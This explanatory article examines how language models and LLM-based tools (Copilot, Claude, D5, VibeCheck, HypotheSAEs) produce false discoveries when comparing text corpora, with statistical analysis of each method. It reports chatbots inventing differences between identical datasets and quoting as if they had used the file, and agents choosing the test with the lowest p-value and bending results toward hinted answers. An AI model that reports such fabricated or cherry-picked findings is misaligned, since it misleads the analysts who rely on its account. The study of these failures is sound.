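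For a second trial, Kucharski had a language model write 200 statements about career aspirations, then made five copies labelled US, UK, France, Germany and Italy. Copilot again described how the countries differed. When Kucharski asked for more depth, it ran a keyword count, which gave the same result for all five countries. Copilot then offered a more detailed breakdown rather than concluding that the responses were the same. In this breakdown, Italians were three times as likely as the British to want a career in the arts, and Americans were 1.5 times as focused on business as the French, though both ratios should have been exactly 1.

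### Stereotypes and neutral labels

Kucharski attributes the answers to associations the language model had already learned about different groups. Artistic Italians and business-minded Americans are familiar stereotypes, and other studies show that models exaggerate how much group membership determines people's views. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared real survey answers with answers that models gave when simulating the respondents. In the US General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but in the simulated answers they explained 60–69%. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. Some of the models also exaggerated differences between countries on nearly every question tested. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, also found that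 simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

A label can also change how a model judges the same text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models make 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed with one another when they had no information about the source. When the prompt attributed the statements to Chinese people, all four gave lower agreement scores. The experiment was much larger than Kucharski's, but the models judged statements one at a time and did not compare groups.

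However, stereotypes about named countries can't be the whole explanation. Frailey (2026), in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, repeated both trials with Kucharski's data but replaced the country names with numbers, expecting Copilot to find no differences. It still described Country 1 as expressing emotions in a "vivid, metaphorical, and sensory-rich way" and Country 2 as more direct and absolute. In the careers data, it claimed that the five countries favoured different verbs, such as "I dream" or "I plan". It also gave each numbered country a real flag, such as the German flag for Country 4, which it described as "structured, professional, policy-oriented".

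Because of the flags, Kucharski's explanation remains possible. The labels still contained the word "country", and the model may have supplied its own nationalities. Labels such as "group A" would have made a cleaner test. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. Kucharski asked how the countries differ, which presupposes that they do, and Frailey asked the chatbot to look for differences. A reader of Kucharski's post suggested asking the same question with no data attached, to see whether the answer would be much the same. The blog post *LLMs are great at giving the expected shape of an answer* (2026) describes a similar finding by Asadi and colleagues, that models can write convincing descriptions of images they haven't been given.

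### Would a better model have caught it?

Frailey and the technology news site The Decoder found that several models better than Copilot spotted the duplicates. The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* describes a repeat of the careers trial with several chatbots.

| Trial | Identical data | Chatbot and mode | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kucharski | Emotions and careers, named countries | Copilot, "auto" | Invented differences |
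| Frailey | Emotions and careers, numbered countries | Copilot, "smart" | Invented differences |
| Frailey | Emotions, numbered countries | Copilot, "think deeper" | Invented differences |
| Frailey | Emotions and careers, numbered countries | Claude Opus 4.6 | No differences |
| The Decoder | Careers | Copilot, "auto"; Gemini Flash 3.5 | Invented differences |
| The Decoder | Careers | ChatGPT Instant; Claude Opus 4.7; thinking modes of Copilot and Gemini | Duplicates found |

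Running code seems to have allowed Claude to detect that the two countries' responses were identical. It wrote short Python programs and found that the 4,000 responses about emotions contained only 400 distinct statements, each equally common in both countries. It also suggested that the dataset might be a test. The fast modes of Copilot and Gemini instead reported stereotypes, with quotations that made it look as if they had used the file.

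A "thinking" mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before answering, does not reliably solve the problem. Copilot's thinking mode caught the duplicates in The Decoder's test but not in Frailey's. The two tests used different data, and neither source reports a success rate over repeated runs, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Kucharski also mentions follow-up trials by readers in which Claude reportedly recognised that the data were fake, but miscounted the statements in one run and hallucinated in another after a prompt told it to act as a statistics expert.

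The choice of model also matters less if people just use the default. Kucharski used the default version of Copilot that comes with a Microsoft 365 Business account, and cites a report that about 97% of Copilot use is of this version. Because it is easy to name a better model after seeing the failure, Kucharski advises anyone who thinks another model or prompt would do better to write down the expected result before trying it.

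### Chance differences between random groups

Frailey suspected that Claude had succeeded only because the duplication was so obvious, so Frailey tried a harder test. Claude generated 1,000 unique survey responses, Frailey randomly assigned each a country number from one to five, and Claude then analysed them. It produced charts and a short report of "real but moderate" differences between the countries in opening verbs, certainty, sentence structure and themes.

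The differences that Claude described may well be in the file, as Frailey accepts, so a recount could confirm every one of them. They are false discoveries because the labels were random. Copilot, by contrast, invented differences, and counting the arts careers would have shown the same number for Italy and the UK. Running code protects against invented differences, but it can make chance differences more convincing because they come with correct numbers and charts.

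Identical data sets are an easy test because one exact comparison shows that they match. With random labels, the counts nearly always differ, so the analyst has to know how large a gap chance can produce. Suppose that 1,000 responses are randomly divided among five countries, 200 to each, and that 30% of all responses begin with "I want". The gap between the countries with the highest and lowest shares will average about 7.5 percentage points. In about 29% of random labellings, this gap will be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary two-group test, because picking out the two extremes amounts to comparing all ten pairs of countries. If the analyst examines ten independent features this way, the chance of at least one significant result is about 97%. Shuffling the labels again and repeating the analysis would show that such gaps are normal.

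Real surveys resemble Frailey's random groups much more than Kucharski's copies. People in two countries who feel the same way still phrase it differently, so a program has no duplicates to find, and simple counts may miss what the responses have in common. *LLMs are great at giving the expected shape of an answer* argues that even sophisticated models might then fall back on stereotypes. A model could also combine the two failures by picking, from the many chance differences, the ones that fit stereotypes of each country.

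Analysts often try to avoid this by having a model classify each response separately and then counting the results. Kucharski warns that the classifications can still be inconsistent, because the model processes each response without the rest of the dataset. They can also be biased even if the country labels are hidden, since the wording of a text may reveal who wrote it. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, all of which rated texts in African American English differently from texts in standard American English on qualities such as professional tone and anger. If one group uses such a dialect more than another, biased classification can create a difference between the groups.

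The chatbot trials are too few and too informal to show how often any of this happens. They consist of a handful of prompts to particular products, which companies change frequently, and Frailey describes only one analysis with random labels. None of the trials included a dataset with a known difference, so a chatbot that always answered "no difference" would have passed them all. It is also unclear whether Claude would have described a genuine difference in stronger terms than "real but moderate".

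### Larger tests

Researchers have run more systematic tests on tables and numbers. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, a model that writes and runs its own analysis code, on 11 datasets. Each came with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football players with darker skin get more red cards. The researchers shuffled every column of each dataset independently, which destroys any relationship between the columns, and ran the model 100 times per dataset. Sometimes it still answered with a strong "yes". In some of these cases it had misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it had tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

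Asking for a confidence estimate did not help much. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent review each analysis and predict how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. On the shuffled data, the correlation between these predictions and the results of the other runs was only 0.18.

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured error rates for newer models. Each model received 700 months of simulated financial returns and eight possible predictors, and had to decide whether it could forecast better than the historical average. In 110 of the samples, no predictor had any effect. A conventional test with a correction for multiple testing gave a false positive in 8% of these. The models gave false positives more often: 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 34% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Qwen3-32B and 44% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

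Liu then added a sentence to the prompt for the three commercial models, telling them to report success only if the result was significant at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried. False positives fell to between 0% and 3%, but the models also missed more real effects. When a predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns, Opus detected it in 45% of samples, down from 74%, and Sol in 6%, down from 59%.

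A hint about the expected answer also made a large difference. In a separate set of samples, some with a real effect and some without, Opus reported success in 61% when told that earlier research had found a genuine signal, and in 32% when told that success was very unlikely. This makes it more plausible that the leading questions influenced Copilot's answers, although Liu's task involved no text.

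Repeated searching can produce false findings even when the model uses a valid test each time. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) gave each of eleven models 240 simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. The models revised their analysis over ten rounds and saw the p-value each time. They got a significant result in 9.6–12.5% of experiments, depending on the model, instead of the expected 5%. When they had to commit to each version of the analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4–7.9%.

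*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from a Llama 2 model with answers from a version trained to forget Harry Potter. The prompts covered 135 topics related to values and personality, on which this training should have had little effect. For each topic, a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and was instructed to describe a difference, which it did every time. A second model then used each description to judge which version had written a set of held-out answers. None of the 135 descriptions passed this test after Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%. The two versions were not identical, however, since about ten of 50 descriptions passed when the prompts asked for factual completions.

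## Differences proposed by one language model and checked by another

Pope and colleagues divided the work between two models in 2022, when a prompt could hold only a few texts. A proposer reads a few texts and suggests hypotheses about how the corpora differ, and a verifier checks each hypothesis on many more texts. Judging whether one statement fits one text is much easier than comparing thousands of texts, and these judgments produce numbers that an analyst can test. False differences can still get through, because the best of many guesses can look good by chance and because verifiers make mistakes.

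### Sixty hypotheses and five answers

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* introduced the design with GPT-3 as the proposer. The system worked as follows:

1. A classifier learned to tell the two corpora apart. The system ranked the texts by the classifier's confidence, to find those most typical of their corpus.
2. The system built 30 prompts, each with five texts from each corpus. It drew the texts for ten prompts from the top 5% of the ranking, for ten from the top 20%, and for ten from all the texts.
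3. GPT-3 completed each prompt twice, which gave 60 hypotheses, such as "is more positive". The system cut each completion at the first comma or full stop, so that a hypothesis made only one claim.
4. The system drew 400 random pairs of texts, one from each corpus. It asked the verifier, a question-answering model called UnifiedQA, whether the statement was truer of the first text than of the second, then swapped the texts and asked again.
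5. A pair scored 1 if both answers supported the hypothesis, 0 if both contradicted it, and ½ if the verifier gave the same answer in both orders.
6. The system reported the five hypotheses with the highest average scores.

The benchmark consisted of 54 pairs of corpora for which people had already described the difference, such as "is related to sports". The best of the system's five answers had mostly the same meaning as a human description in 31 cases and came close in another ten, for a total of 76%. A smaller version of GPT-3, with no special training and no verifier, reached 7%. Adding the verifier raised this to 31%, and training the proposer on examples raised it to 61%.

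The remaining 24% is not a false discovery rate, because a pair counted as a success if any of the five answers fitted. A system that gave one right answer and four false ones every time would have scored 100%. If only the top-ranked answer counts, the success rate drops from 76% to 59%. An answer could also be true without matching the human description. For one dataset, the human description was "is a more objective description of what happened", and the system answered "is a plot summary of a film". The raters classed this as unrelated, but the dataset's creators had taken the objective sentences from plot summaries.

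All 54 pairs also contained a real difference, so the benchmark could not test how the system behaves when there is none. The system still reports five differences in that case, because it ranks the 60 hypotheses and keeps the top five without checking whether any does better than chance.

### The best of 60 worthless hypotheses

Suppose an analyst gives the system two identical corpora, as Kucharski did with Copilot. Each pair of texts is then as likely to score 1 as 0, so the expected score of every hypothesis is 0.5. The actual scores vary because the 400 pairs are random. They vary most if the verifier never gives the same answer in both orders, since each pair then scores 0 or 1 like the toss of a coin. The standard error of a hypothesis's average score is

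0.5 / √400 = 0.025

If the 60 scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest of them will be 2.32 standard errors above the mean on average:

0.5 + 2.32 × 0.025 ≈ 0.56

The fifth-highest score will be about 0.54, so all five reported hypotheses will seem to beat chance. In about one comparison in 20, the best hypothesis will score above 0.58.

These figures are too high if the verifier often gives the same answer in both orders. If it does so for half the pairs, the best score falls to about 0.54. Paraphrases among the 60 hypotheses also lower it, because they reduce the number of separate attempts. However, the best score could be higher than 0.56 with two different samples from one source. The 2022 system held out no texts for checking, so the proposer could describe a chance difference and the verifier could then confirm it on the same texts.

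Large differences score well above this range. When the system described groups of similar Wikipedia sentences and people judged the pairs, its best descriptions averaged 0.80. But a modest real difference can score lower than the best of 60 worthless hypotheses. Zhong and colleagues later published comparable figures, from human ratings, of 0.53 to 0.73 for eight differences between real corpora.

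### D5 and the two halves of each corpus

D5, which Zhong and colleagues built in 2023, can report that it has found nothing. It also takes into account the user's goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. Zhong and colleagues ran it on OpenD5, their collection of 675 comparison problems, in which a corpus has about 17,000 texts on average. D5 explores only half of each corpus, and the other half is reserved for people to validate what it finds.

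D5 aims to find hypotheses with high validity. The validity of a hypothesis h about corpora A and B is

V(h) = (average of T(h, x) over the texts x in A) − (average of T(h, x) over the texts x in B)

T(h, x) measures, from 0 to 1, how certain people are that h is true of text x. Three crowdworkers rate each text on a five-step scale from "certainly no" to "certainly yes", and T is the average of their ratings. If every rating were a plain yes or no, V would be the share of texts in one corpus for which h is true minus the share in the other. In the example of the doctor, where 61 of 1,000 reports in one group and 40 of 1,000 in the other mention paranoia, V would be 0.021.

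Human ratings are too expensive for thousands of hypotheses, so D5 estimates V with a verifier, a version of Google's Flan-T5 language model that Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,138 human-rated examples. The estimate, V′, uses the same formula as V, but with the verifier's ratings instead of human ones and texts from the exploration half instead of the validation half. GPT-3 proposes 60 hypotheses about what is more common in corpus A and 60 about what is more common in corpus B. D5 then applies a t-test to the verifier's ratings for each hypothesis and discards any hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001.

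That threshold is fairly strict. If the tests are valid, testing 120 hypotheses that describe no real difference produces an average of 0.12 false findings per comparison. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would require p-values below about 0.0004, which is not much stricter.

The tests are not quite valid, though, because D5 runs them on the same half that supplied the proposer's texts. The effect depends on how many of those texts the proposer saw. D5 used about ten prompts per problem with up to 25 texts from each corpus, so the proposer saw at most about 250 of the 8,500 exploration texts in an average corpus. Suppose that 10% of the texts in both sources have some feature, but that by chance it appears in 16% of the 250 texts from corpus A and 10% of those from corpus B, and the proposer suggests it as a difference. The 250 texts add only about 0.18 percentage points (6 × 250/8,500)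 to the gap in the whole exploration half, where the standard error is about 0.46 points, but this still raises the chance of passing the test from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

The bias is greater in a small corpus because the proposer reads a larger share of the texts. Like the 2022 system, D5 also uses a classifier to pick typical texts for its prompts. It trains the classifier on the exploration half, so the selected texts may show patterns that arose by chance across that whole half. Running the verifier's test on the validation half would have avoided both problems.

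### From 3,296 discoveries to 13

D5 reported 3,296 discoveries, about five per problem, after testing 675 × 120 = 81,000 hypotheses at a threshold of 0.001. If the tests were valid, the expected number of worthless hypotheses passing by chance is at most 81, or 2.5% of the discoveries, even if the hypotheses depend on one another. If each worthless hypothesis instead had the inflated 0.3% chance of passing from the example above, that limit would be about 240, or 7%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the discoveries, provided that the texts were sampled independently.

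The human check covered 21 discoveries and cost about $1,500. Zhong and colleagues selected them by hand, looking for discoveries that were relevant to the goal, represented typical uses and needed no expert knowledge to judge. They also wanted discoveries that were likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 texts from the validation half. Thirteen of the 21 passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 10%.

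Selecting candidates that looked likely to pass does not invalidate this guarantee, because the tests used fresh texts. A false discovery that looked strong in the exploration half had no advantage in the validation half. Most of the 21 candidates also came from different pairs of corpora, which makes the tests close to independent. However, with 21 tests, the limit for the 13th-smallest p-value is 0.10 × 13/21 = 0.062, and the largest published p-value is 0.070. Applied strictly, the procedure would keep 12 discoveries and drop the finding that ABC News headlines mentioned disasters and crimes more often in 2010 than in 2014.

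The 21 discoveries were picked partly because they seemed likely to pass, so they are a poor guide to the other 3,275, which the guarantee does not cover. People confirmed 62% of the 21, and the share would probably have been lower for discoveries picked at random.

Zhong and colleagues chose sample sizes at which a gap as large as the verifier's estimate would give a p-value of 0.005. If the human ratings had shown gaps that large, about 18 of the 21 discoveries would have had p-values below the study's cut-off of 0.07. Only 13 did, which suggests that the verifier's estimates were too high, although it doesn't prove that the other eight discoveries were false.

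### Disagreement between the verifier and human judges

The 13 confirmed discoveries show the same tendency. The verifier's gap was larger than the human raters' gap in every case, averaging 29 percentage points against 12. The table lists seven of these discoveries.

| Discovery | Verifier's gap | Verifier's p-value | Human gap | Human p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's speeches on immigrants argue for "fair and just treatment" more than Trump's | 35 points | 2 × 10⁻⁷³ | 16 points | 0.0001 |
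| Reviews of a low-price airline mention lack of legroom more | 38 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 16 | 0.001 |
| Women mention children or family more in happy moments | 11 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 | 0.00001 |
| News headlines from 2020 discuss coronavirus more than those from 2019 | 27 | 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | 21 | 0.0001 |
| One group of poems uses vivid imagery and metaphors more | 45 | 5 × 10⁻⁶⁴ | 9 | 0.02 |
| Tweets by bots contain business or finance keywords more than tweets by people | 35 | 1 × 10⁻⁹⁵ | 8 | 0.03 |
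| Headlines from 2010 mention disasters and crimes more than those from 2014 | 9 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 0.07 |

For the first discovery, the p-value is 2 × 10⁻⁷³ with the verifier's ratings and 0.0001 with the crowdworkers'. Much of this difference arises because the verifier can rate thousands of texts, while the crowdworkers rated fewer than 200. But the gap also fell, from 35 points with the verifier to 16 with the crowdworkers. The verifier's p-value implies that its gap had a standard error of only about 2 points, so chance in the exploration half can explain little of the drop. The rest must come from differences in how the verifier and the crowdworkers rated texts.

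Some of this may come from how the crowdworkers used the rating scale. A worker who chose "likely yes" gave a text 0.75 rather than 1, and if many workers avoided the ends of the scale, all the human gaps would shrink without any real disagreement. This would not change the order of the discoveries, so the rank correlation is a fairer comparison. It was 71%, but with only 13 discoveries, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 25% to 90%. The correlation also leaves out the eight discoveries that failed, where the disagreement may well have been greater.

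Human ratings agreed with the verifier much more closely on some statements than on others. For coronavirus, the gap between the corpora in human ratings was more than three-quarters of the verifier's, but for vivid imagery it was only a fifth. Literary style is hard to define, but the gap for business and finance keywords also fell, from 35 points with the verifier to 8 with humans, so the verifier's p-value is a poor guide even for statements that sound concrete.

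### How a systematic error becomes significant

A verifier that makes more mistakes on one corpus than on the other can create a false difference, as in the earlier example where it labeled ordinary worry as paranoia. The t-test can't detect this because it treats the verifier's answers as correct, and adding more text makes the false difference more statistically significant.

In their instructions to crowdworkers, Zhong and colleagues pair the statement "mentions that the breakfast is good on the airline" with a text that praises the staff and the flight but never mentions breakfast. They told the workers to answer "certainly no", because people tend to assume that a pleased customer praised everything, a mistake that a verifier can also make.

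Suppose nobody in either corpus mentions breakfast, but corpus A has more happy reviews, and the verifier wrongly marks 5% of the texts in A and 3% of those in B as mentioning breakfast. With 100 texts per corpus, this 2-point gap has a one-sided p-value of about 0.24. The p-value falls to 0.011 with 1,000 texts and to about 10⁻¹¹ with 8,500, the size of an average exploration half. The false finding would typically pass D5's threshold of 0.001 once each corpus had about 1,800 texts.

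Neither held-out texts nor label shuffling would expose this error. Happy reviews are also more common in corpus A in the validation half, so the verifier makes the same mistake at the same rates. If the analyst shuffles the labels, the happy reviews spread evenly over both corpora and the gap disappears, as it would for a true finding. The corpora differ in happiness rather than in breakfasts. Most pairs of corpora that people want to compare differ in many ways, and any of these differences can produce false findings about something related.

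Human ratings of a sample are a better check if people do not share the verifier's bias. They matter most when the gap is only a few points, because a small difference in error rates can then account for all of it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that such a difference can even reverse the gap's direction.

### SynD5 and its distractors

Nobody knows all the true differences between two real corpora, so Zhong and colleagues also built SynD5, a set of 300 artificial problems with known answers. Each problem has two corpora of ten texts each, written by language models. The corpora differ in two ways, only one of which is relevant to the goal. If the goal is to compare topics, for example, corpus A might be mostly about sport and entirely in English, and corpus B mostly about art and entirely in French. The language is a distractor that separates the corpora perfectly, while the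 topic applies to 60%, 80% or 100% of the texts.

The system gave one answer per problem, and Claude 1.3 judged whether it was equivalent to the correct one. The system picked the hypothesis with the largest estimated gap when it used the verifier, and otherwise picked one of the proposer's hypotheses at random.

| Proposer | Goal in the prompt | With verifier | Without verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
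| GPT-4 | yes | 27% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | no | 15% | 5% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | yes | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | no | 2% | 1% |

When the prompt included the goal, the verifier roughly tripled the accuracy of both models. The effect was similar in a version that used *New York Times* articles, where the corpora differed in topic and location. GPT-4 was right on 55% of these problems with the verifier and 22% without it.

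SynD5 measures how often a system finds the difference that the user wants, so the 73% of the best system's answers that counted as wrong were not necessarily false. "Is in English" counts as wrong even though it is true, and so does an answer that is nearly right. When the judge also accepted answers similar to the right one, GPT-4's accuracy with the goal and the verifier rose from 27% to 53%. Like the 2022 benchmark, SynD5 contains no pairs without a difference.

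The verifier can make matters worse in such a test because it ranks hypotheses by the size of the gap, and no gap can be larger than the distractor's 100 points. If the proposer suggests "is in English", an accurate verifier will rank it at least as high as the right answer. Only the goal in the prompt makes the proposer less likely to suggest it.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) reports a similar test with summaries of bills from the US Congress. The two corpora differed in six topics, and the system had to find the differences in the three social policy topics. Xu and colleagues then made these three topics rarer in one of the corpora. When all six topics were equally common, a language model given the topics of interest scored 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true differences.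 When the relative weight of the social policy topics fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the score dropped to 0.08, below the 0.23 of a random baseline. A model given a few examples tends to describe the most common contrasts, even when the user has asked for others.

### Held-out text in later systems

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adapted the design to compare two language models' answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o reads the answers in small batches and proposes "vibes", which are scales such as formal to friendly. Two other models judge which answer in each pair is higher on the scale. Each judge is given the pair in both orders, and counts as undecided if its choice depends on the order. A pair scores 1 or −1 depending on which model's answer is judged higher, or 0 if the result is undecided. The average over all pairs is the vibe's separability score. VibeCheck drops a vibe if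 the judges agree too little or if the absolute value of this score is below 0.05. It then looks for further vibes in the answers that the existing ones don't distinguish, usually for three rounds.

The threshold of 0.05 gives weak protection against chance. In the largest comparison, between Llama 3 and two rival models, the search used 839 pairs of answers. If the judges always picked a side, the score of a worthless vibe would have a standard error of 1/√839 ≈ 0.035, and about 15% of worthless vibes would pass. In a comparison of answers to 218 maths problems, 46% would pass. If the judges were undecided about half of the pairs, the pass rates would be 4% and 30%.

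For the final evaluation, Dunlap and colleagues hold out about half of the prompts and test how well the ten best vibes together identify which model wrote an answer. The accuracy was 80% in the Llama 3 comparison and 97% for the maths problems, compared with 50% for guessing. At least some of the vibes must therefore reflect real differences in how the judges rated the answers, but the test does not show which ones. A few strong vibes could produce this accuracy even if the others were false. The paper also gives p-values for individual vibes but describes no correction for multiple tests.

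The judges in Dunlap and colleagues' study also made clear mistakes. When asked which way the parabola x = ay² opens if a is negative, the right answer is left, but the judge preferred "down" for technical accuracy. Dunlap and colleagues warn that their judges are often wrong and that a second run can produce different vibes. One finding has firmer support because they counted words directly and found that "I", "we" and "you" appeared three times as often in Llama's answers.

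Other studies differ in how they check their hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues built VibeCheck-style baselines with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had a judge measure each proposed difference on every response, including those used in the search. Pope and colleagues, who criticised VibeCheck for lacking rigorous statistical validation, applied a Benjamini–Hochberg correction to tests on held-out prompts. On their prompts about values and personality, none of the 135 hypotheses about the Harry Potter model passed. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning should differ much more from its original, and an average of 108 out of 135 hypotheses about it passed.

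Even a hypothesis that passes such a test may describe the difference badly. Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 known personas and compared its answers with those of the same model without the instruction. They used 35 contexts per persona, each a set of prompts about a different trait. Nearly 99% of the contexts gave a hypothesis that passed, but only 65% gave one that matched the persona, according to a language-model judge. The others mostly described related but vaguer traits. Many hypotheses also combined several claims, and a verifier can identify the right model from one true claim even if the rest are false. The 2022 system avoided this by cutting each hypothesis at the first comma.

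Newer models make thorough checks much cheaper. The human check of D5 cost about $70 per discovery, whereas Pope and colleagues pay about $0.09 to generate a hypothesis and test it with a model. At that price, an analyst could test all 3,296 of D5's discoveries on held-out text for about $300 and have humans rate only those that pass. Newer verifiers should also make fewer mistakes, since larger ones were more accurate in 2022. But cheaper checks also let analysts use larger corpora, in which a smaller bias is enough to produce a tiny p-value. Analysts still need statistical safeguards when they use better models, since Madras and colleagues measured false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95 in 2026.

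## Hypotheses from sparse autoencoders, tested on held-out text

A proposer that reads 50 texts can only suggest differences that appear in those 50. Instead, an analyst can measure thousands of features on every text in both corpora, pick out the ones that differ, and ask a language model only to name them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, HypotheSAEs, and tests its hypotheses on held-out texts. These tests protect well against chance differences, but a name may still not fit its feature, and a real difference may have a cause the analyst hasn't considered.

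### How a sparse autoencoder describes a text

HypotheSAEs works on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The OpenAI model that Movva and colleagues used produces 1,536 numbers per text. A significant difference between two corpora in any one of these numbers would be hard to interpret, because each number responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

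A sparse autoencoder turns the embedding into a short list of features that are easier to name. It is a small network with two parts:

encoder: z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b) + c))

decoder: ê = W₂z + b

The encoder takes the embedding e and calculates a score for each of M features. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU replaces any negative score with zero. Each feature has its own list of 1,536 numbers, and the decoder adds these lists together in proportion to the few remaining scores to produce ê, an approximation of e. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b and c to minimize the squared error ‖e − ê‖² over the corpus.

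For speeches in the US Congress, Movva and colleagues chose M = 4,096 and k = 32. The network has to describe each speech with at most 32 of 4,096 features, which it can do well only if the features correspond to things that recur across speeches. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the resulting features, including ones for the national debt, postal reform and people called Katie or Kathryn. A larger M gives more specific features. With 16 features, an autoencoder for restaurant reviews might have one for prices, and with 32 it might have separate ones for high and low prices.

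### From features to hypotheses

Suppose an analyst wants to know how speeches by Republicans differ from those by Democrats. The party is then the label that HypotheSAEs tries to predict, and the system works in three steps:

1. It trains an autoencoder on the embeddings of the training texts and records how strongly each text activates each feature. This step doesn't use the labels.
2. It selects features with a lasso, a regression that predicts the label from all the features at once, with a penalty that forces most of their weights to zero. The system adjusts the penalty until exactly 20 features have a non-zero weight.
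3. It shows GPT-4o ten texts that activate a selected feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and asks for a concept that is present in the first group and absent from the second. It does this three times per feature. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, checks each name on 200 texts, and the system keeps the name that agrees best with the feature.

The method is cheap because only the third step needs a language model. Movva and colleagues processed 114,000 speech excerpts in 18 minutes for $1.29. Two rival systems that rely more on language models each took over nine hours to process only 20,000 excerpts, and cost $70 and $11.

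The second step returns 20 features even if the labels are random, just as the 2022 system always reported its five best hypotheses. The only protection against false discoveries is testing the 20 sentences on texts not used in any of the three steps.

### How many hypotheses held up

Movva and colleagues first tested whether HypotheSAEs could recover known answers. They took 11,979 Wikipedia articles, labeled those on the five most common topics 1 and the rest 0, and asked for five hypotheses. They scored each hypothesis with F1, which combines precision (the share of the articles it picks out that belong to the topic) and recall (the share of the topic's articles that it picks out). HypotheSAEs averaged 0.58. BERTopic, which clusters embeddings and has a language model name the clusters, scored 0.48. NLParam and HypoGeniC, which use more compute, both scored 0.15.

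Some hypotheses were less accurate than they sounded. For articles on Atlantic tropical cyclones, the system proposed "is about hurricanes or tropical storms". A language model judged this equivalent to the topic, but the hypothesis had an F1 score of only 0.52, probably because it is also true of articles about storms in other oceans.

The tests on real data used three collections:

- Headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown its readers different headlines for the same article. The label was which of two headlines got more clicks, and the held-out set had about 4,400 pairs.
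- Restaurant reviews from Yelp, with 10,000 held out. The label was the star rating.
- Speeches in Congress from 2005 to 2007, with 12,000 held out. The label was the speaker's party.

For each collection, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each of the 20 hypotheses was true of each held-out text. Movva and colleagues then fitted a regression to predict the label from all 20 judgments, and counted a hypothesis as significant if its p-value was below 0.0025, the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests at the 5% level. They evaluated the competing methods in the same way.

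| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

If all 60 null hypotheses were true, a threshold of 0.0025 would produce 0.15 significant findings on average, so chance can explain almost none of the 45. The same is true of a larger run on the speeches, where 33 of 100 hypotheses were significant. Of these, 28 remained significant when the regression also included counts of 300 partisan phrases that economists had identified in an earlier study, so those 28 add information beyond the phrase counts.

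The 15 hypotheses that failed may still be true. The regression tests whether a hypothesis helps to predict the label when the other 19 are already in the model, so a true hypothesis can fail because it nearly duplicates another. Such overlap partly explains why the other methods had fewer significant hypotheses. HypoGeniC's hypotheses about restaurants overlapped heavily, and two of the significant ones were about disappointment with the overall experience. As a set, however, its hypotheses predicted the ratings slightly better than those of HypotheSAEs.

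A regression of this kind can also make a hypothesis significant when the two corpora hardly differ on it. One of the 15 significant hypotheses about speeches was that Republicans discuss economic growth more. Speeches that mention growth were only about one percentage point more likely to be by Republicans. With 12,000 speeches, the standard error of that difference is at least 0.9 points, so it would not be significant on its own. It becomes significant only when the regression controls for the other 19 hypotheses. A reader who sees only the hypothesis will assume that the test measured the simple difference.

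The calculation for chance findings also assumes that the held-out texts are independent. Movva and colleagues held out only one excerpt per speech and kept all excerpts from a speech on the same side of the split, but they describe no such rule for speakers. With thousands of speeches by a few hundred politicians, most speakers must appear on both sides. One of the autoencoder's features responds to North Dakota, whose three members of Congress at the time were all Democrats. Mentions of the state would predict the party in the held-out speeches too, even though the evidence comes from three people. Splitting the data by speaker and treating each speaker as one observation in the test would avoid this.

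### The feature and its name

The lasso selects a feature, but the reader gets a sentence that a language model wrote after seeing 20 texts. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much can go wrong in between. They measure the strength of a feature by its separation score S, which is the gap between the average label of texts that have the feature and that of texts that don't. If the label lies between 0 and 1, then

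|S(name) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / q

Precision and recall measure how well the name predicts when the feature is active. The divisor q is the share of texts without the feature or the share to which the name does not apply, whichever is smaller. It is close to 1 for most features because they are rare.

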